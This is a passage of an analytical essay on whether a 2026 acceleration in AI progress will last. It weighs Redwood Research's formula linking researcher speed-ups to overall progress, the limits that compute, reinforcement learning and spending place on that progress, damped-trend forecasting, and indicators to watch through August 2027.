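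When researchers work faster, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because they still need computing power for experiments and training. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough conversion, in which research speed rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed and algorithms account for two thirds of progress. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect.

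| Researchers' speed | Speed of algorithmic research | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (the post's own guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |

The exponent is a guess, and Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At a researcher speed of 4, that range gives an overall pace of 1.3 to 2.1 times the previous pace. At an exponent of 0.55, the twelvefold gains reported in Anthropic's Slack polls would nearly triple the pace. That is far more than METR's figure of 1.9, so either the polls or the formula must be far wrong.

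Changes in these numbers are a better guide than their level to whether a burst will continue. If AI makes researchers 2.8 times as fast and the figure then stops rising, the pace of progress rises once, by about half. It then gradually falls as ideas get harder to find, unless the company adds people or chips. So evidence that AI currently helps a lot is not enough to predict further acceleration.

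### How the gains could run out

AI is likely to help with some parts of research much more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each need 50 hours of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, so training is 1.8 times as fast. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.5 hours, which makes training only 9% faster. Training cannot become more than twice as fast as it was originally unless the first process also improves.

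A spurt like this could look the same as the start of a lasting acceleration. It is most likely in tasks where software can check the results using little compute, such as making existing programs run faster. Choosing a new design for a model is harder to check, because the evidence may come only after an expensive training run.

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot soon clears the low branches, and the remaining apples are harder to reach. Likewise, each stronger model could bring quick gains followed by a lull.

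METR's study of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible gives some idea of how hard the later gains are. According to the technology news site The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast. Each 1% of extra speed took people roughly 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026, and they contributed little. But the models started from a program that people had already optimised heavily, so the study doesn't show how much they could add to a newer problem.

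Progress could also continue on AI research while slowing elsewhere. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common assumption that automating AI research would quickly lead to superhuman ability in every field. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for this kind of uneven progress. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so progress on programming and mathematics benchmarks could keep accelerating while progress on work that is hard to check does not. An analyst who follows only those benchmarks would then conclude that the burst was continuing, while most users of AI would see little sign of it.

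#### Limits to reinforcement learning and computing power

Reinforcement learning probably drove much of the speed-up in 2024, perhaps because developers were spending little on it and could multiply that spending cheaply. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget.

Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the returns are also poor. Using OpenAI's published charts for its o1 model, he estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model reason for 100 times as long. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase would take about six years. His estimate relies on one company's charts for one early reasoning model, and better methods could change the relationship. The point about the low base is harder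 to dispute, because no company can devote more than its whole budget to one kind of training.

Increased spending on AI agents for research may also have contributed to faster progress in 2026, but it can't keep growing at the same rate. The programmer Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's use of AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Another hundredfold rise would cost $60,000 a day for each researcher.

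Computing power in general has more room to grow, but not without limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used to train leading models has grown. If both trends continued, the share of all AI chips needed for the largest training runs would double roughly every two years. At least 20 American data-centre projects were also cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. In Redwood Research's formula, if training runs stopped growing, about a third of progress would be lost directly, and a shortage of chips for experiments would slow algorithmic research as well.

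Money could relieve these shortages, since better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This loop already operates within AI companies, although they finance most of their spending through outside investment. Investors can fund a burst long before it earns anything, but they can also stop before the technology reaches its limits. The history of invention gives little reason to expect growth to sustain innovation. One analysis that Silverberg reports found that innovation predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, but found no influence of productivity growth on innovation.

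### What forecasters do with a new trend

The fastest estimates are partly due to chance, so part of an apparent speed-up usually disappears when more data arrive. This is regression to the mean, and an analyst can correct for it by combining the estimate with a prior expectation. METR estimates a slope ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the analyst expected beforehand that about two thirds of companies would have a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, weighting the expectation and the estimate by their precision gives a ratio of about 1.5. If the expected range was 0.7 to 1.5, the result is about 1.7.

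Even if the estimate is right, the pace may not last. Farmer and Lafond's study of technology costs suggests how much of an unusually fast year's excess over the average to carry forward. With their carry-over of 0.63, a year that beats the average by 7 points leads to a forecast of about 3 points above average for the next year and a return to the average the year after. Some continuation is therefore normal even if the underlying pace hasn't changed.

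Forecasters of sales and other business data often use a damped trend, which assumes that growth gradually slows. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie introduced the method in 1985, and it has a good record in forecasting competitions. If the current gain is b a year and the damping factor is φ, the forecast gain over h years is:

b × (φ + φ² + ... + φʰ)

With φ at 1, the trend continues unchanged. With φ at 0.8, each year's gain is 20% smaller than the one before. For a burst, it usually makes more sense to damp only the increase in pace, because AI had been improving for years before it sped up. The table applies both versions to an index that used to gain 8 points a year and now gains 15.

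| Years ahead | New pace continues | Extra pace fades | Whole trend fades | Old pace returns at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13.6 | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 26.1 | 21.6 | 16 |
| 3 | 45 | 37.7 | 29.3 | 24 |
| 5 | 75 | 58.8 | 40.3 | 40 |

For the first year, the damped forecast, in which the extra pace fades, stays within 1.4 points of the undamped one, which is less than the uncertainty in many models' scores. By the fifth year the gap is 16 points. A forecaster can therefore assume that a burst will continue for a year or so without much risk from the choice of curve, but a five-year forecast depends heavily on that choice. Nobody can estimate the damping parameter φ well for AI, because too few bursts have ended.

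Surveys offer another starting point. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR pilot study from August 2025 that asked how likely it was that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other forecasting questions. Both groups answered before the speed-up at Anthropic and would presumably give higher figures now.

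### How earlier extrapolations fared

Extrapolations of AI trends have been both too high and too low. A forecast that extended OpenAI's 2018 trend in training compute would have been far too high, as Carey had warned because of the cost. An easy way to test whether a trend can continue is to check how much money or how many chips it would require. Growth in the use of AI agents at OpenAI also fails this test because of the cost.

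Extending METR's long-run trend in time horizons from March 2025 would have given too low a forecast, because that trend included years of slower progress. A forecaster who had relied on METR's first, limited evidence of faster growth in 2024 would have done better, even though the longer baseline is normally the cautious choice.

The ECI's faster pace has continued so far. Some of the models released since GPT-5 were already in the data Epoch AI used for its first fit, so this is a weaker test than a true forecast, but a return to the old pace would have been obvious.

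Trends also fail when people apply them to a different kind of work, as Naam found when he compared METR's chart with OpenAI's internal research tasks. These cases are too few to establish an error rate, and people remember striking successes and failures better than ordinary ones. Still, the cases suggest extending a trend only on the measure it came from, and for not much longer than it has already lasted. The faster pace has lasted about two years on the ECI and about one year at Anthropic.

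### Signs to watch over the next year

By August 2027, it should be fairly clear from the ECI whether the burst has continued. The trend line stood at 164.5 points in mid-August 2026 and rises by 14.2 points a year. The other signs in the table are less precise but would reveal more about the cause.

| What to measure | If the burst continues | If it fades |
|---|---|---|
| Public ECI frontier in August 2027 | About 179 points | 171 to 173 points |
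| Anthropic's AECI | Still gains about 29 points a year | Gains closer to 15 points a year |
| Research gain per ECI point | Rises towards 15% or more | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Tasks that a computer can't grade | Begin to speed up as well | Keep their old pace |
| Work needed for each further 1% on a fixed research problem | Stays level or falls | Rises with each new record |

A frontier well above 179 points would suggest a new burst on top of the one from 2024. It would not by itself show that AI was causing the burst, because a company could produce the same result with an unusually large training run. If the evidence were a single strong model in the summer of 2027, it would also be hard to tell a one-time jump from a change in the rate of progress.

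The research gain per ECI point is closest to the feedback condition, but outsiders can't measure it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and suggest randomised trials of how much each better model helps. A company could give some teams its newest model a few weeks before other teams, then compare the value of their finished research. This would be slow and difficult, but far more informative than asking staff how productive they feel.

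A slowdown in the supply of chips would be a harsher test. If progress kept its pace while computing power grew more slowly, better methods would have to be making up the difference, and AI help would be a plausible reason. If progress slowed too, the burst would have depended on inputs that companies can't keep multiplying.
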